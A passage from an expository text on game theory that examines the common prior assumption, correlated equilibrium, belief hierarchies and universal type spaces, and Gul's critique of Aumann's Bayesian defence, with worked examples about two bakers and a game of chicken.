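The distribution also leaves out some of what the players believe at the interim stage. A driver might swerve in two cells, nearly sure in the first that the other driver will drive on and much less sure in the second. The proof adds these cells together, so the distribution keeps only the average of the two beliefs. Forges and Ray cite a 2020 paper by Bach and Perea showing that two descriptions of a correlated equilibrium can agree on the outcomes ex ante but differ in the players' interim beliefs.

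Since the states specify everyone's actions, the shared prior also gives each player probabilities for her own actions, which some theorists reject. Dekel and Siniscalchi use a model without such beliefs and find that a common prior then implies less. In their example, one type of the row player thinks her opponent is equally likely to play L or C. Her actions T and M each have an expected payoff of 3.5, so either is rational. But under the prior, this type plays T only when her opponent plays C, and in that case T gives her 0, while M would give her 2. Her opponent's action can be inferred from her own action but not from her type. Every player in the example is rational, and this is common belief, yet the distribution of actions is not a correlated equilibrium. To recover the theorem, Dekel and Siniscalchi add the condition that a player's action provides no information about the others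 beyond what her type provides.

### Rationality without a common prior

When priors differ, the proof gives what Aumann called a subjective correlated equilibrium, in which each player's actions are best under her own prior. The zero-sum game in which both players expected to win 3 is an example. With a shared prior, the row player's expected winnings must equal the column player's expected losses, and the only correlated equilibrium is for both to play Safe.

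Aumann found that the subjective concept rules out very little in other games too. In any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (an action is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better), there is a subjective correlated equilibrium in which both players give every outcome positive probability. There is also one in which each player expects nearly the highest payoff the game offers her. Treating different priors as mistakes does not by itself restore any of the lost restrictions. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos proved that different priors and errors in processing information can be interchanged without changing the players' decision problems.

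Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, showed that common knowledge of rationality restricts players who need not share a prior to rationalizable actions, but does not restrict them further. These are the actions left after repeatedly deleting every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the other players' remaining actions. The concept is called correlated rationalizability if a player with several opponents may believe that their actions are correlated. She need not suspect collusion to believe this. In an example of Aumann's, a player knows that her two opponents went to the same business school but doesn't know what it teaches, so she expects them to act alike without knowing what they will do.

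Such a belief can make an otherwise irrational action rational. Suppose a third player can bet that player 1 goes up, that player 1 goes down, or that players 1 and 2 make matching choices. A winning bet on player 1 pays 1, and a winning bet on a match pays 0.7. If she thinks the two opponents choose independently, one of the bets on player 1 is always better than the bet on a match. If she is certain that they will match but thinks up and down equally likely, the bet on a match is worth 0.7 and each bet on player 1 is worth 0.5.

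Brandenburger and Dekel's main result is that correlated rationalizability gives the same payoffs as a form of subjective correlated equilibrium. Every rationalizable action is a best reply to some belief about the others' rationalizable actions. If a mediator recommends only such actions, and each player who receives a recommendation holds a belief that justifies it, everyone obeys. This construction always works because the players can have different priors, so one player's beliefs don't have to fit another's. Conversely, every action played in such an equilibrium is a best reply to a belief about the others' actions in that equilibrium, so it is rationalizable.

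The equivalence requires players to choose optimally even in cells to which their own priors gave probability zero. Otherwise, a row player who is certain that the first of two states will occur could plan to play a dominated action in the second without lowering her ex ante expected payoff. A column player who thinks the two states equally likely may then respond to that threat, even though no rational player would carry it out at the interim stage. Under a common prior, the requirement does not change the set of equilibrium outcomes, because a state that one player rules out in advance has probability zero for everyone.

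Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, take from the economist Douglas Bernheim a game in which the common prior makes a large difference:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| M | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| B | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Every action in this game is rationalizable. The row player would choose T if she expected R, and the column player would choose R if he expected B. She would choose B if she expected L, and he would choose L if he expected T, which completes the cycle. M and C are best replies to each other. Common knowledge of rationality therefore rules out no action, and the players may play T and L, each believing they had outguessed the other. If they also share a prior, they can play only M and C.

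### Bets against the whole group

Nau and McCardle derived correlated equilibrium without assuming a common prior. They started from the statistician Bruno de Finetti's argument that a rational person should not accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. A person who avoids such sets acts as if she assigned probabilities to events.

To apply this to games, they add an outside observer who bets with the players. A player who chooses T over M shows that she prefers T's payoff to M's. She should therefore accept a bet that applies only if she plays T and pays her what T earns minus what M would have earned. The observer must choose the size of each such bet before seeing what the players do.

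In Bernheim's game, suppose the observer makes one bet of this kind for each alternative to each of T, B, L and R, and none for M and C. If the players choose T and L, the row player loses 5 on the comparison with M and 7 on the comparison with B, while the column player gains 2 and 7, so the observer gains 3. She never loses, because she also gains 3 in the other three corners of the table, gains 1 if exactly one player takes the middle action, and breaks even only if both do.

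An outcome is jointly coherent if the observer has no set of bets that never loses and makes a profit at that outcome. Nau and McCardle proved that the jointly coherent outcomes are exactly those with positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Under a correlated equilibrium, each bet has an expected value of at least zero for the player who accepts it, so the observer cannot expect to profit from any combination of bets. If she also never loses, she must break even at every outcome with positive probability, so those outcomes are jointly coherent. The converse follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, which guarantees that if no set of bets makes a profit at an outcome without ever losing, some correlated equilibrium gives that outcome positive probability.

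On this account, the common prior is a conclusion about how the players behave. They act as if they shared some distribution, but neither has to believe it or even have exact probabilities. Several distributions may fit the same outcome.

The conclusion still depends on a strong assumption about groups. If it is common knowledge that each player avoids sure losses of her own, the players are left with the correlated rationalizable actions. Nau and McCardle reach correlated equilibrium by also ruling out sure losses that the players make together, and this added requirement has the same effect as assuming a common prior. But a row player who chooses T because she expects R has no reason of her own to refuse the observer's bets, since she expects to win them. Alice and Bob were in the same position when they bet on the accuracy of her signal. Someone who thinks that rational people can make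 such bets will not accept the added requirement.

### Learning from repeated play

A correlated equilibrium can also describe how often players have taken each combination of actions. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) studied two players who play a game repeatedly, each forecasting the other's action in every round and playing a best reply to that forecast. Forecasts are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies in the long run. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Foster and Vohra proved that if both players' forecasts are calibrated, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

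The proof resembles the addition of cells in Aumann's theorem. In the rounds of chicken where the row driver swerved, her forecasts may have differed, but swerving was a best reply to each of them and so also to their average. Because she is calibrated, that average approaches how often the other driver swerved in those rounds. Swerving was therefore a best reply to his behavior in those rounds, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

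The players must also break ties consistently. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player always forecasts that the other will play heads with probability 1/2, so neither cares which side to play, and both play tails in odd rounds and heads in even rounds. Their forecasts are calibrated, but the coins match every time, so the same player always loses.

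Foster and Vohra also constructed a randomized forecasting method that keeps a player calibrated whatever her opponent does, so she does not need to share his prior or even believe he is rational. In fictitious play, a less careful way of learning, a player treats the overall frequencies of her opponent's past actions as the probabilities of his next one. In a game devised by Lloyd Shapley, players who learn this way cycle through six outcomes, staying longer at each one every time they return to it, and never come close to a correlated equilibrium.

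Foster and Vohra used calibration to give another proof of the link between common priors and correlated equilibrium. Philip Dawid had shown that a Bayesian is certain, by her own prior, that her forecasts will turn out to be calibrated. If the players share a prior, each is certain that everyone's forecasts will be calibrated, and so expects play to approach the set of correlated equilibria. If their priors differ, each player may be certain only that her own forecasts will be calibrated.

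The players in Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* make no forecasts and instead follow a rule called regret matching. Suppose a driver has swerved in six of ten rounds, and the other driver swerved in five of those six. She earned 5 × 6 + 2 = 32 in those six rounds and would have earned 5 × 7 + 0 = 35 by driving on. Her regret for swerving is the difference averaged over all ten rounds, or 0.3. If she swerved in the last round, she now drives on with a probability equal to this regret divided by a large constant, and otherwise swerves again. With a constant of 20, the probability of driving on is 0.015. If the difference had been negative, her regret would have been zero and she would have swerved for certain.

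If every player follows this rule, then with probability one the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. Each difference in average payoff is the sum in the definition of correlated equilibrium, with its sign reversed and frequencies in place of probabilities, so all regrets shrink to zero exactly when the frequencies approach the set. The frequencies may keep moving near the set without settling on one equilibrium. Each player needs to know only her own payoffs and what everyone has done so far, and this shared history coordinates the players much as the mediator's draw does.

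Either method of learning produces a distribution that is a record of past rounds, and nobody needs to have believed it when play began. We could treat the record as a lottery by picking a past round at random and telling a driver only what she did in it. The frequencies would then give her the right odds for what the other driver did, and with enough rounds on record, she would have almost nothing to gain by having acted differently. But this lottery exists only after people have played the same game many times. Ann decides once whether to open a second shop, so she and Bob have no such record.

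## Belief hierarchies: a space of types built without a prior

Without a draw or a record of past games, a modeller has only Ann and Bob's present beliefs to work from. Harsanyi used types to summarize such beliefs, but he did not construct the types from them. Mertens and Zamir (1985) did this without needing a prior in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*.

The construction has to start from a complete description of what the players believe. Dekel and Gul show why with an example. Suppose we know only that some fact p is true, that player 1 knows it and that player 2 does not. A model with two states fits this description if p is true in one and false in the other, and only player 1 can tell them apart. A model with four states fits it too. In the two extra states, player 2 has found out whether p is true, and player 1 cannot tell whether he has. Player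 1 knows that player 2 is ignorant in the two-state model, but in the four-state model she thinks he may not be. Game theorists assume that the players have common knowledge of the model, so a modeller who picks either one gives player 1 a belief that was not in the description.

### One level at a time

In the bakers' case, the facts are their costs. Ann is unsure of Bob's costs, and he is unsure of hers. Ann's first-order belief is her probability that Bob's costs are low, which could be any number from 0 to 1. Bob's is his probability that her costs are low. Ann's second-order belief is a probability distribution over pairs, each consisting of a cost level for Bob and a first-order belief he might hold. In the original table, low-cost Ann assigns probability 2/3 to the pair (low, 4/5) and 1/3 to the pair (high, 2/5). Someone less sure of Bob's beliefs might spread her probability over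 many more pairs.

Low-cost Ann's third-order belief also covers Bob's second-order beliefs. She gives probability 2/3 to a low-cost Bob and 1/3 to a high-cost Bob. The low-cost Bob gives probability 4/5 to an Ann with low costs and a first-order belief of 2/3, and 1/5 to an Ann with high costs and a first-order belief of 1/4. The high-cost Bob gives these two possibilities probabilities 2/5 and 3/5.

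The general recipe is simplest when two players are unsure about the same set of facts, S. Let Δ(X) be the set of all probability distributions on a set X. Then define

X₀ = S, X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀), X₂ = X₁ × Δ(X₁), and so on.

A player's first-order belief is in Δ(X₀), her second-order belief is in Δ(X₁), and her belief of order k is in Δ(Xₖ₋₁). Her belief hierarchy is the infinite list of these beliefs.

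A second-order belief must cover the facts and the other player's beliefs jointly. Dekel and Siniscalchi illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose H or T and want to make the same choice. Player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to choose H or T. She also thinks he is equally likely to be certain that she will choose H or certain that she will choose T. We can't tell from these separate probabilities whether she believes he is rational. She may think he chooses H when he expects H and T when he expects T, in which case she is certain that he is rational. Or she may think he always chooses the opposite of what he expects, in which case she is certain that he is not.

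Dekel and Siniscalchi want a theory to start from what is observable, at least in principle, and they argue that belief hierarchies qualify because people can bet on them. Player 1 can bet on what player 2 will do, or on both what she will do and how she will bet, and so on up the levels. They caution that the bets give the players new actions and payoffs, which may change what they expect of each other. But none of these bets requires a player to report what she believed before she had her private information.

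### Coherence

Each level of a hierarchy covers everything in the level below, so two levels can contradict each other. Suppose Ann's first-order belief gives probability 2/3 to Bob having low costs, but her second-order belief gives a total probability of 1/2 to the pairs in which he has low costs. She then has two different probabilities for the same event. A hierarchy is coherent if this never happens. Formally, for every k ≥ 2, her belief of order k gives every event in Xₖ₋₂ the same probability as her belief of order k − 1 does. Mertens and Zamir also let a player have beliefs about her own beliefs, so they require her to be certain of what those beliefs are.

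A coherent hierarchy is equivalent to a single belief, by a theorem of Andrei Kolmogorov. Suppose a person states probabilities for the first toss in an endless series of coin tosses, then for the first two together, then for the first three, and so on, and each statement agrees with the one before. The theorem implies that exactly one distribution over endless series fits all her statements. Similarly, if Ann's hierarchy is coherent, exactly one distribution over Bob's costs and his whole hierarchy fits every level of her beliefs.

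However, a coherent Ann may still give positive probability to incoherent hierarchies for Bob. An incoherent Bob has no single belief about Ann's hierarchy, so she cannot work out what he believes about it. The construction therefore also requires common belief in coherence, which means that each player is certain that the other's hierarchy is coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. A process of elimination finds the hierarchies that meet this condition. It starts with the set of all coherent hierarchies, removes any whose holder is not certain that the other player's hierarchy is in the set, and repeats this step with those that remain. T is the set of hierarchies that survive every round.

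Dekel and Gul point out that common belief in coherence replaces the informal assumption that the model is common knowledge. They find the new assumption less controversial. Ann does not have to know how Bob got his information, only that his beliefs do not contradict one another.

### The universal type space

Mertens and Zamir proved that each hierarchy in T corresponds to exactly one distribution over the facts and the other player's hierarchies in T, and that each such distribution corresponds to a hierarchy. For two players, this means that

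T = Δ(S × T),

where the equals sign stands for a one-to-one correspondence that preserves beliefs. With n players, T corresponds to Δ(S × Tⁿ⁻¹), and a state of the world consists of the facts and a type for each player. Harsanyi had described a type as, in part, a belief about other players' types, which sounds circular. The construction avoids the circle by first defining types as lists of beliefs built up from S. The equation is then a theorem about those lists.

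Brandenburger and Dekel's *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (1993) gave a more elementary proof. Mertens and Zamir had assumed that the set of facts is compact, as any finite set or closed interval is. Brandenburger and Dekel assumed instead that it is a complete separable metric space, which allows, for example, a quantity that could be any real number. Oyama's *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (2015) goes through their argument and shows that any other type space satisfying similar conditions has a counterpart inside T.

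We find the counterpart of the bakers' model in T by working out the full hierarchy of each of its four types. This gives two hierarchies for Ann and two for Bob. With either of hers, Ann is certain that Bob has one of his two, and likewise for Bob. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (Heifetz and Samet 1998) uses this idea to define a universal type space as one into which every type space on the same facts can be mapped in exactly one way that preserves beliefs. There is essentially only one such space. If there were two, mapping the first into the second and back would preserve beliefs. Leaving every type where it was would also preserve beliefs, and only one map from the first space to itself can do this, so the round trip must return every type to its starting point. The same holds for a round trip from the second space, so the two spaces differ only in their labels. Types in a model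 that have the same hierarchy, called redundant types, all map to the same point in the universal space.

The universal type space rules out only beliefs that violate coherence or common belief in coherence. Smaller models rule out more, often implicitly. In the bakers' model, for instance, it is common knowledge that Ann assigns probability either 2/3 or 1/4 to Bob having low costs. But the universal space is uncountably large even if there are only two possible facts, so economists usually work with a few types. Mertens and Zamir partly justified this by proving that finite models can approximate arbitrarily closely any closed part of the space whose types are all certain that the others' types belong to it. Their notion of closeness depends on finitely many levels of belief at a time, and players who are close in this sense may still behave differently. Later authors proposed stricter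 notions under which behaviour changes more smoothly with beliefs, and Hellwig (2016) showed that the correspondence between hierarchies and beliefs is continuous in both directions under two of these as well.

Kolmogorov's theorem requires the assumptions about the set of facts. Heifetz and Samet showed in *Coherent beliefs are not always types* (1999) that without these assumptions, some coherent hierarchies correspond to no type. They started from a known sequence of distributions over longer and longer lists. Each distribution agrees with the one before, but no distribution over infinite lists agrees with them all. They then turned the lists into beliefs. The first item became the true state of the facts, the second became what agent 1 is certain of, the third what agent 1 is certain that agent 2 is certain of, and so on. Agent 2's beliefs about these items form a coherent hierarchy,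 but no belief about agent 1's whole hierarchy agrees with all of them.

In their 1998 paper, Heifetz and Samet had nevertheless shown that a universal type space exists for any set of facts on which one can define probabilities. They collected the hierarchies of all the types that occur in any type space, rather than taking every coherent hierarchy. Each hierarchy they collected comes with a belief about the others' whole hierarchies, taken from the type space in which it occurs. When the set of facts is finite, as it is for the bakers, the two methods give the same space.

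The construction depends on probability, however. Heifetz and Samet report that no universal space exists for models that describe only what people know. Dekel and Gul explain the difference with a case in which player 3 wonders whether p is common knowledge between players 1 and 2. They give two models that agree on every finite statement about who knows what, but only in one does player 3 know that p is not common knowledge between the other two. If player 3 has probabilities, the finite levels determine his probability that p is common knowledge. He assigns some probability to the others both knowing p, the same or a lower probability to their also knowing that they both know it, and so on. The limit of this sequence is his probability of common knowledge.

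### Beliefs without a prior

The universal type space gives each type a belief about the facts and the other players' types, but it does not give any type a probability of occurring. Mertens and Zamir remark, after building it, that they have said nothing yet about which state is the actual one or how it comes about. Dekel and Gul also note that the construction supplies only probabilities conditional on each player's information. The models in the earlier sections derived those conditional probabilities from a prior, whereas the universal type space starts with them.

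The bakers' beliefs show how much this leaves open. Let w be a probability that Ann's costs are low. Combining w with the beliefs of her two types gives a distribution over the four states:

| | Bob's costs low | Bob's costs high |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's costs low | 2w/3 | w/3 |
| Ann's costs high | (1 − w)/4 | 3(1 − w)/4 |

For any w strictly between 0 and 1, conditioning this distribution on Ann's costs gives the beliefs of her two types, so her beliefs about Bob's costs do not determine w. The distribution also fits Bob's beliefs only if w is 0.6. No value of w fits the earlier variant in which high-cost Bob's belief was different, but the four types in that variant still belong to the universal space. Mertens and Zamir emphasise that even when a common prior exists, it follows from what the players believe about each other, not from a further belief about how the state was selected.

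Such a model may include states that every player knows to be false. Dekel and Gul give an example with four states, which we can tell as a story about the bakers. Let p be the fact that the town's flour merchant is closing down. Ann and Bob have each heard the news, but neither knows whether the other has, and this uncertainty is common knowledge.

| State | Is p true? | Does Ann know p? | Does Bob know p? |
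|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| b | Yes | Yes | No |
| c | Yes | No | Yes |
| d | No | No | No |

Ann's partition has the cells {a, b} and {c, d}, and Bob's has {a, c} and {b, d}. The true state is a. Ann cannot rule out b, in which Bob has not heard the news. In b, Bob would think that the merchant might be staying, so the model also needs state d, in which he is staying. Similarly, Bob cannot rule out c, in which Ann has not heard the news.

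Both bakers know that d is not the actual state, since both know that the merchant is closing. But the modeller cannot delete d, because p would then be true in every remaining state and so would be common knowledge, which contradicts the story. Dekel and Gul call b, c and d artificial constructs. The bakers can imagine these situations, but the model includes them only to record what the bakers think about each other.

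Now suppose that each type of each baker thinks the two states in its cell are equally likely. The only common prior that fits these beliefs assigns probability 1/4 to every state, and so to the merchant staying. Yet both bakers are certain that he is closing, and they may never have assigned probability 1/4 to his staying.

Dekel and Gul accept some uses of the constructed model. For example, they accept the assumption that rationality is common knowledge in state a, because it uses the other states only to describe the players' beliefs about each other. They object to the CPA because it requires those states to mean more than that. Gul argued elsewhere, in a dispute with Aumann, that a prior over such states has no meaning.

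## Gul's objection to the prior stage and Aumann's reply

Aumann claimed in his 1987 paper that equilibrium is "an unavoidable consequence" of the Bayesian view of the world. A Bayesian bases her decisions on her preferences and current probabilities, which are her own opinions. Aumann's theorem also needs a prior that all the players share. Gul (1998) asked in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* what that prior represents, and argued that neither of two ways to read the model supports Aumann's claim.

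On the prior reading, the model describes a history in which the players first held the beliefs in the prior, and then each learned something, updated and acted. Hédoin quotes Gul as saying that the prior stage, on this reading, "actually occurred at some previous time". The oil firms fit this reading, as do the bakers in the town where everyone read the odds of the draw. On the hierarchy reading, the model describes only what the players believe at one moment. Each state is a label for a combination of belief hierarchies, and there was no earlier stage. The bakers in the other town, where no draw took place, fit this reading.

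### States that the players know to be false

Gul objected that the hierarchy reading leaves the prior without a meaning. He wrote in a 1996 draft that it becomes impossible to "associate the prior stage with a sensible thought experiment", a remark that Bonanno and Nehring (1996) quote in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*. In the story of the flour merchant, for example, both bakers know that he is closing down, yet the common prior gives a probability of 1/4 to state d, in which he stays.

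This prior probability of 1/4 doesn't describe what the two bakers believed before the news reached either of them. They may have been certain then that the merchant would stay, or may never have thought about it. In either case, the model correctly describes what they believe today, and its prior is the same.

Gul concluded that in such cases "we do not know what it is that we would be accepting" if we accepted the CPA. Aumann's conclusion has the same problem as his assumption, because a correlated equilibrium is a property of the distribution of actions under the prior. If the prior represents neither anyone's beliefs nor real odds, it is unclear what we can learn about the players from the theorem.

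Dekel and Gul argued that Savage's theory, which derives a person's probabilities from her preferences between bets, cannot supply the missing prior. In state a, Ann knows that the true state is a or b. If we offer her a choice between a small prize if the state is a or b and a prize of any size if it is c or d, she takes the small prize. Her preferences therefore imply a probability of zero for c and d, while the common prior gives them 1/2. To derive 1/2 by Savage's method, we would need her preferences conditional on states she already knows to be false. She may be willing to answer questions about such preferences, but they don't affect any decision she faces.

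Dekel and Gul doubted ex ante efficiency for the same reason, since it too needs a prior. Suppose the town council proposes that Ann pay 3 thousand if her costs are low and receive 4 thousand if they are high. If the probability of low costs is 0.6, as in the original table, the scheme is worth 4 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.2 thousand to her ex ante. If the probability were 0.5, it would be worth 0.5 thousand. Whether Ann gains ex ante therefore depends on a probability that nobody in the town without a draw has ever believed. At the interim stage, low-cost Ann opposes the scheme and high-cost Ann supports it, whatever the prior.

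### The outside observer

Aumann partly anticipated these complaints in 1987. He wrote that his model describes the point of view of an outside observer, who does not know what signals the players received or what they will do. He called this observer a surrogate for "the ignorance of the system as a whole", by which he meant that the players' signals are not common knowledge. He noted that all economic models of private information are written from this perspective.

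Aumann also wrote that the descriptions of the states involve no real knowledge and are only a kind of code book or dictionary, and that the partitions are different ways of classifying its entries. He called the partitions and priors common knowledge only in an informal sense, because players within the model can know only events, and a prior is not an event. Each player decides using her own prior and partition, so the theorem does not depend on whether she "knows" anyone else's.

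This explains why a model of Ann's situation should include states she knows to be false, since she has to consider a Bob who does not know what she knows. But it does not explain why those states should have unconditional probabilities. To decide, low-cost Ann uses her own beliefs about Bob and perhaps his beliefs about her, but never the table's probability of 0.6 that her costs are low. Hédoin quotes Brandenburger and Dekel making the same point, that the conditional probabilities matter for decisions and the priors do not.

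The observer can use the 0.6 because he doesn't know Ann's costs. But other observers could have different opinions. One might assign a probability of 0.5 to Ann's costs being low, and then he could not agree with both bakers about what each should believe given their information. The CPA amounts to the claim that there is a possible observer whose opinions, conditioned on each player's information, are exactly that player's beliefs. This does not require anyone to have been at an earlier stage. The assumption still needs a justification, though, because imagining an observer's standpoint does not explain why the players' beliefs should fit together in a way that makes such an observer possible.

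### Beliefs about one's own actions

On the prior reading, the prior has a clear meaning because the players actually held it. Gul objected that this reading is "distinctively non-Bayesian". Savage's axioms do not imply that a person and her rivals once held the same opinions, or that each knew the others' opinions. As Hédoin explains, common knowledge of the priors is a matter of notation on the hierarchy reading but a strong factual assumption on the prior reading. For example, two bakers could have held the same opinion about the town's prospects last spring without either knowing the other's opinion.

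Gul also objected that Aumann's prior gives players beliefs about their own actions. Savage's states describe everything relevant except what the decision-maker will do, which is up to her, but Aumann's prior also covers her own choice. In chicken with the mediator's draw, the row driver's prior assigns probability 1/3 to her driving on. Hédoin observes that if this is the driver's own belief about what she will do, the old difficulties in interpreting mixed strategies seem to return.

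Such a belief is also an odd guide to betting. Suppose that before the draw somebody offers the row driver a bet that pays her 3 if she drives on and costs her 1 if she swerves. If she assigns probability 1/3 to driving on, the bet's expected value is 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1/3. But once she accepts, she will drive on whatever the mediator recommends. If she hears "swerve" and the other driver still follows his instructions, driving on gives her 3.5 + 3 = 6.5, and swerving gives her 4 − 1 = 3. She is certain to win the bet, so the expected value of 1/3 did not measure what it was worth to her.

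With a mediator, the objection is easy to answer, because the driver's 1/3 is her probability of hearing "drive on", and she plans to follow the recommendation. Aumann gave a general version of this answer. He wrote that including a player's action in the description of a state does not limit her freedom and is only a convenient way to express that the other players do not know what she will choose. She conditions on the information that leads her to choose as she does, which may also be evidence about the other players, but she does not treat her choice itself as evidence about theirs.

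The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma. In Aumann's version, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to both cooperating and 1/2 to both defecting. A player who treated her own choice as evidence would expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she would cooperate. Aumann's definition of rationality rules this out, because a player who is about to cooperate believes that the other will too, and she must hold that belief fixed when she considers defecting. Defecting would then bring her 6, so cooperating is irrational and this prior is not a correlated equilibrium. Dekel and Gul make the same point about the argument that symmetry should lead both players to cooperate. A player who considers acting differently can't keep assuming that the prediction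 about her own behaviour is correct.

Aumann's answer assumes that each choice is based on some information. This assumption fails in Dekel and Siniscalchi's example of rational players who do not play a correlated equilibrium. One type of the row player is indifferent between T and M, yet under the prior she plays T only when her opponent plays C. She has no information that could explain this correlation.

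The example also complicates the link between common priors and betting. Suppose an observer who holds the prior offers this type a bet that applies only if she plays T, paying her 3 if her opponent plays L and costing her 2 if he plays C. She gives L and C probability 1/2 each, so she values the bet at 0.5. The observer expects to win 2 whenever the bet applies. Both are therefore willing to bet, which the usual no-betting result rules out because her beliefs about her opponent come from the observer's prior.

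But the observer has overlooked the bet's effect on her choice. The bet raises the value of T from 3.5 to 4 and leaves M at 3.5, so she will now always play T. If her opponent behaves as before, he will play L half the time, and the observer will lose 0.5 per bet on average. Unlike a bet on the weather, a bet on events that include people's own actions may change what they do, and a test for common priors has to allow for this. Dekel and Siniscalchi's added condition, that actions reveal no more than types do, removes the problem in this example. The observer would then give L and C equal probability after seeing T, and would not offer the bet.

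Aumann can answer the objection about a player's own actions when a signal or other information comes before the choice. Otherwise his theorem needs an extra condition. His answer also treats the probability of a player's action as the opinion of other people or of the observer, whereas the prior reading requires the player to have held that probability herself. Someone who adopts the observer's standpoint to avoid this difficulty gives up the real prior stage, and must then answer Gul's question about what the prior means without such a stage.

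### A hypothetical earlier stage

Aumann replied to Gul in 1998 that the earlier stage need not have existed. According to Hédoin, he pointed out that reasoning from axioms often depends on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". Savage's method, for example, asks a person to rank many bets that nobody will ever offer her. If a theory of individual choice can use such comparisons, Aumann could ask why a theory of several people should not use imaginary situations too.

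Aumann's reply included a theorem about a family of situations that share the same states but differ in how much the players know. If the family includes one situation, it also includes every situation in which some players know less. Aumann assumes that players with the same information have the same probabilities, and that when one player learns something, she updates by Bayes' rule and the others' beliefs don't change. He proves that the players then have a common prior.

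In the bakers' case, the proof starts from their actual situation, in which Ann knows her row of the table and Bob knows his column. The family must therefore also include a situation in which neither knows anything about the costs. They have the same information there, so they hold the same distribution, p. If Ann then learns her costs, her beliefs become p conditioned on her row, while Bob's are still p. If Bob then learns his costs, his beliefs become p conditioned on his column. This is the bakers' actual situation, so p is their common prior.

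The theorem also shows where the problem lies when no common prior exists. In the earlier variant, Bob assigns probability 4/5 to Ann having low costs, whatever his own costs are. His beliefs could come from a prior in which her costs are low with probability 4/5, independently of his. Ann's beliefs could not come from that prior, because her probability that Bob has low costs is 2/3 or 1/4 depending on her own costs. Each baker may have updated perfectly, but they would have disagreed in the situation where neither knew anything. Aumann's assumption about equal information rules out that disagreement.

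This gives an intelligible answer to Gul's question about what we accept when we accept the CPA, namely that the players would have agreed if they had had no private information. But the theorem gives no reason to believe this about Ann and Bob, and Hédoin judges the defence "merely formal and even tautological".

The hypothetical stage also probably does not always make sense. Aumann's framework keeps the states the same while the players' information changes. That is easy to imagine for someone's costs, which are the same whether or not she has looked at her books. In the merchant story, however, the description of state a includes Ann's knowledge that the merchant is closing, so if we take away her knowledge, we are no longer describing a. Because Ann's belief came from a piece of news, we can fix this by redescribing a as the state in which the news reaches both bakers, and then imagining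 them before it arrives. Suppose instead that Bob has a settled impression of Ann's character, formed over years of rivalry, and can't trace it to anything in particular. If a state specifies only that he has this impression, we can't imagine him before the news arrives, because the state includes no news.

Aumann also considered a real prior stage at which the players already disagreed. On his assumptions, differences in information must explain the disagreement, so we can imagine a still earlier stage at which the players agreed. He rejected the possibility that players simply have different priors and know it, writing that there was "no evidence or even argument that such a situation is tenable". Hédoin finds this surprising and points to sports betting markets, where people with the same information seem to disagree all the time. The example is not decisive, because some gamblers bet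 for fun and others think they know more than the rest. But by Aumann's own standard, the claim that all such differences come from information also needs evidence.

Hédoin suggests that the reply is most charitably read as a statement about economists' method, which recalls Aumann's third argument from 1987. But a Bayesian can, without contradicting herself, refuse the commitment to explain behaviour by differences in information, so Gul is still right that equilibrium is not an unavoidable consequence of Bayesian rationality.

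Gul's other charge, that the CPA is meaningless when there was no prior stage, is more open to challenge. Bonanno and Nehring consider his scepticism an important contribution, but they think it is a mistake to draw that conclusion. They interpret the assumption through the players' present beliefs. They find that a weak version of a common prior, which corresponds to the absence of a certain kind of open disagreement, is not enough to recover Aumann's theorem about correlated equilibrium. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (2025) likewise treats the ex ante stage under incomplete information as "at most a fiction". It holds that a common prior can still show that the players' beliefs are consistent with each other, much as a single solution shows that a set of equations can be solved.

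## What a common prior means when there was no earlier stage

Gul illustrated his objection with an example that Bonanno and Nehring also used to answer him. Player 1 knows whether a statement q, such as "it is raining", is true. Player 2 does not, and he is one of two types. The first type gives q probability 0.4, and the second gives it 0.5. Whether or not q is true, player 1 thinks the two types are equally likely. All of this is common knowledge, and no earlier stage produced it.

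There are four states, which we can call w, x, y and z:

| | Player 2 gives q 0.4 | Player 2 gives q 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| q is true | w | x |
| q is false | y | z |

A common prior would have to make w and x equally likely, and also y and z, because player 1 cannot tell the states in either pair apart and thinks them equally likely. It would also have to make x and z equally likely, to match the beliefs of player 2's second type. All four states would then have the same probability. But player 2's first type gives q a probability of 0.4, which requires y to be one and a half times as likely as w, so no common prior exists.

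Aumann's agreement theorem does not reveal the problem. Apart from events that are certain or impossible, there is no event for which both players' probabilities are common knowledge. The disagreement appears only in what they expect from a quantity with several values. Suppose a ticket pays these amounts, in thousands of dollars:

| | Player 2 gives q 0.4 | Player 2 gives q 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| q is true | 0 | 0.22 |
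| q is false | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Player 1 expects 0.11 from the ticket whether q is true or false. The first type of player 2 expects 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12, and the second expects (0.22 + 0.02)/2 = 0.12. So it is common knowledge that player 1 values the ticket at $110 and player 2 values it at $120. If she sells it to him for $115, each of them expects to gain $5 in every state.

We can find such payoffs by going round the table. If the ticket pays nothing in w, it must pay 0.22 in x for player 1 to expect 0.11, then 0.02 in z for player 2 to expect 0.12, and then 0.20 in y for player 1 to expect 0.11 again. The first type of player 2 now expects 0.12, as required. If that type had given q probability 0.5, the players would have had a common prior, but he would have expected only 0.10 and the construction would have failed.

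### No common prior, no shortage of bets

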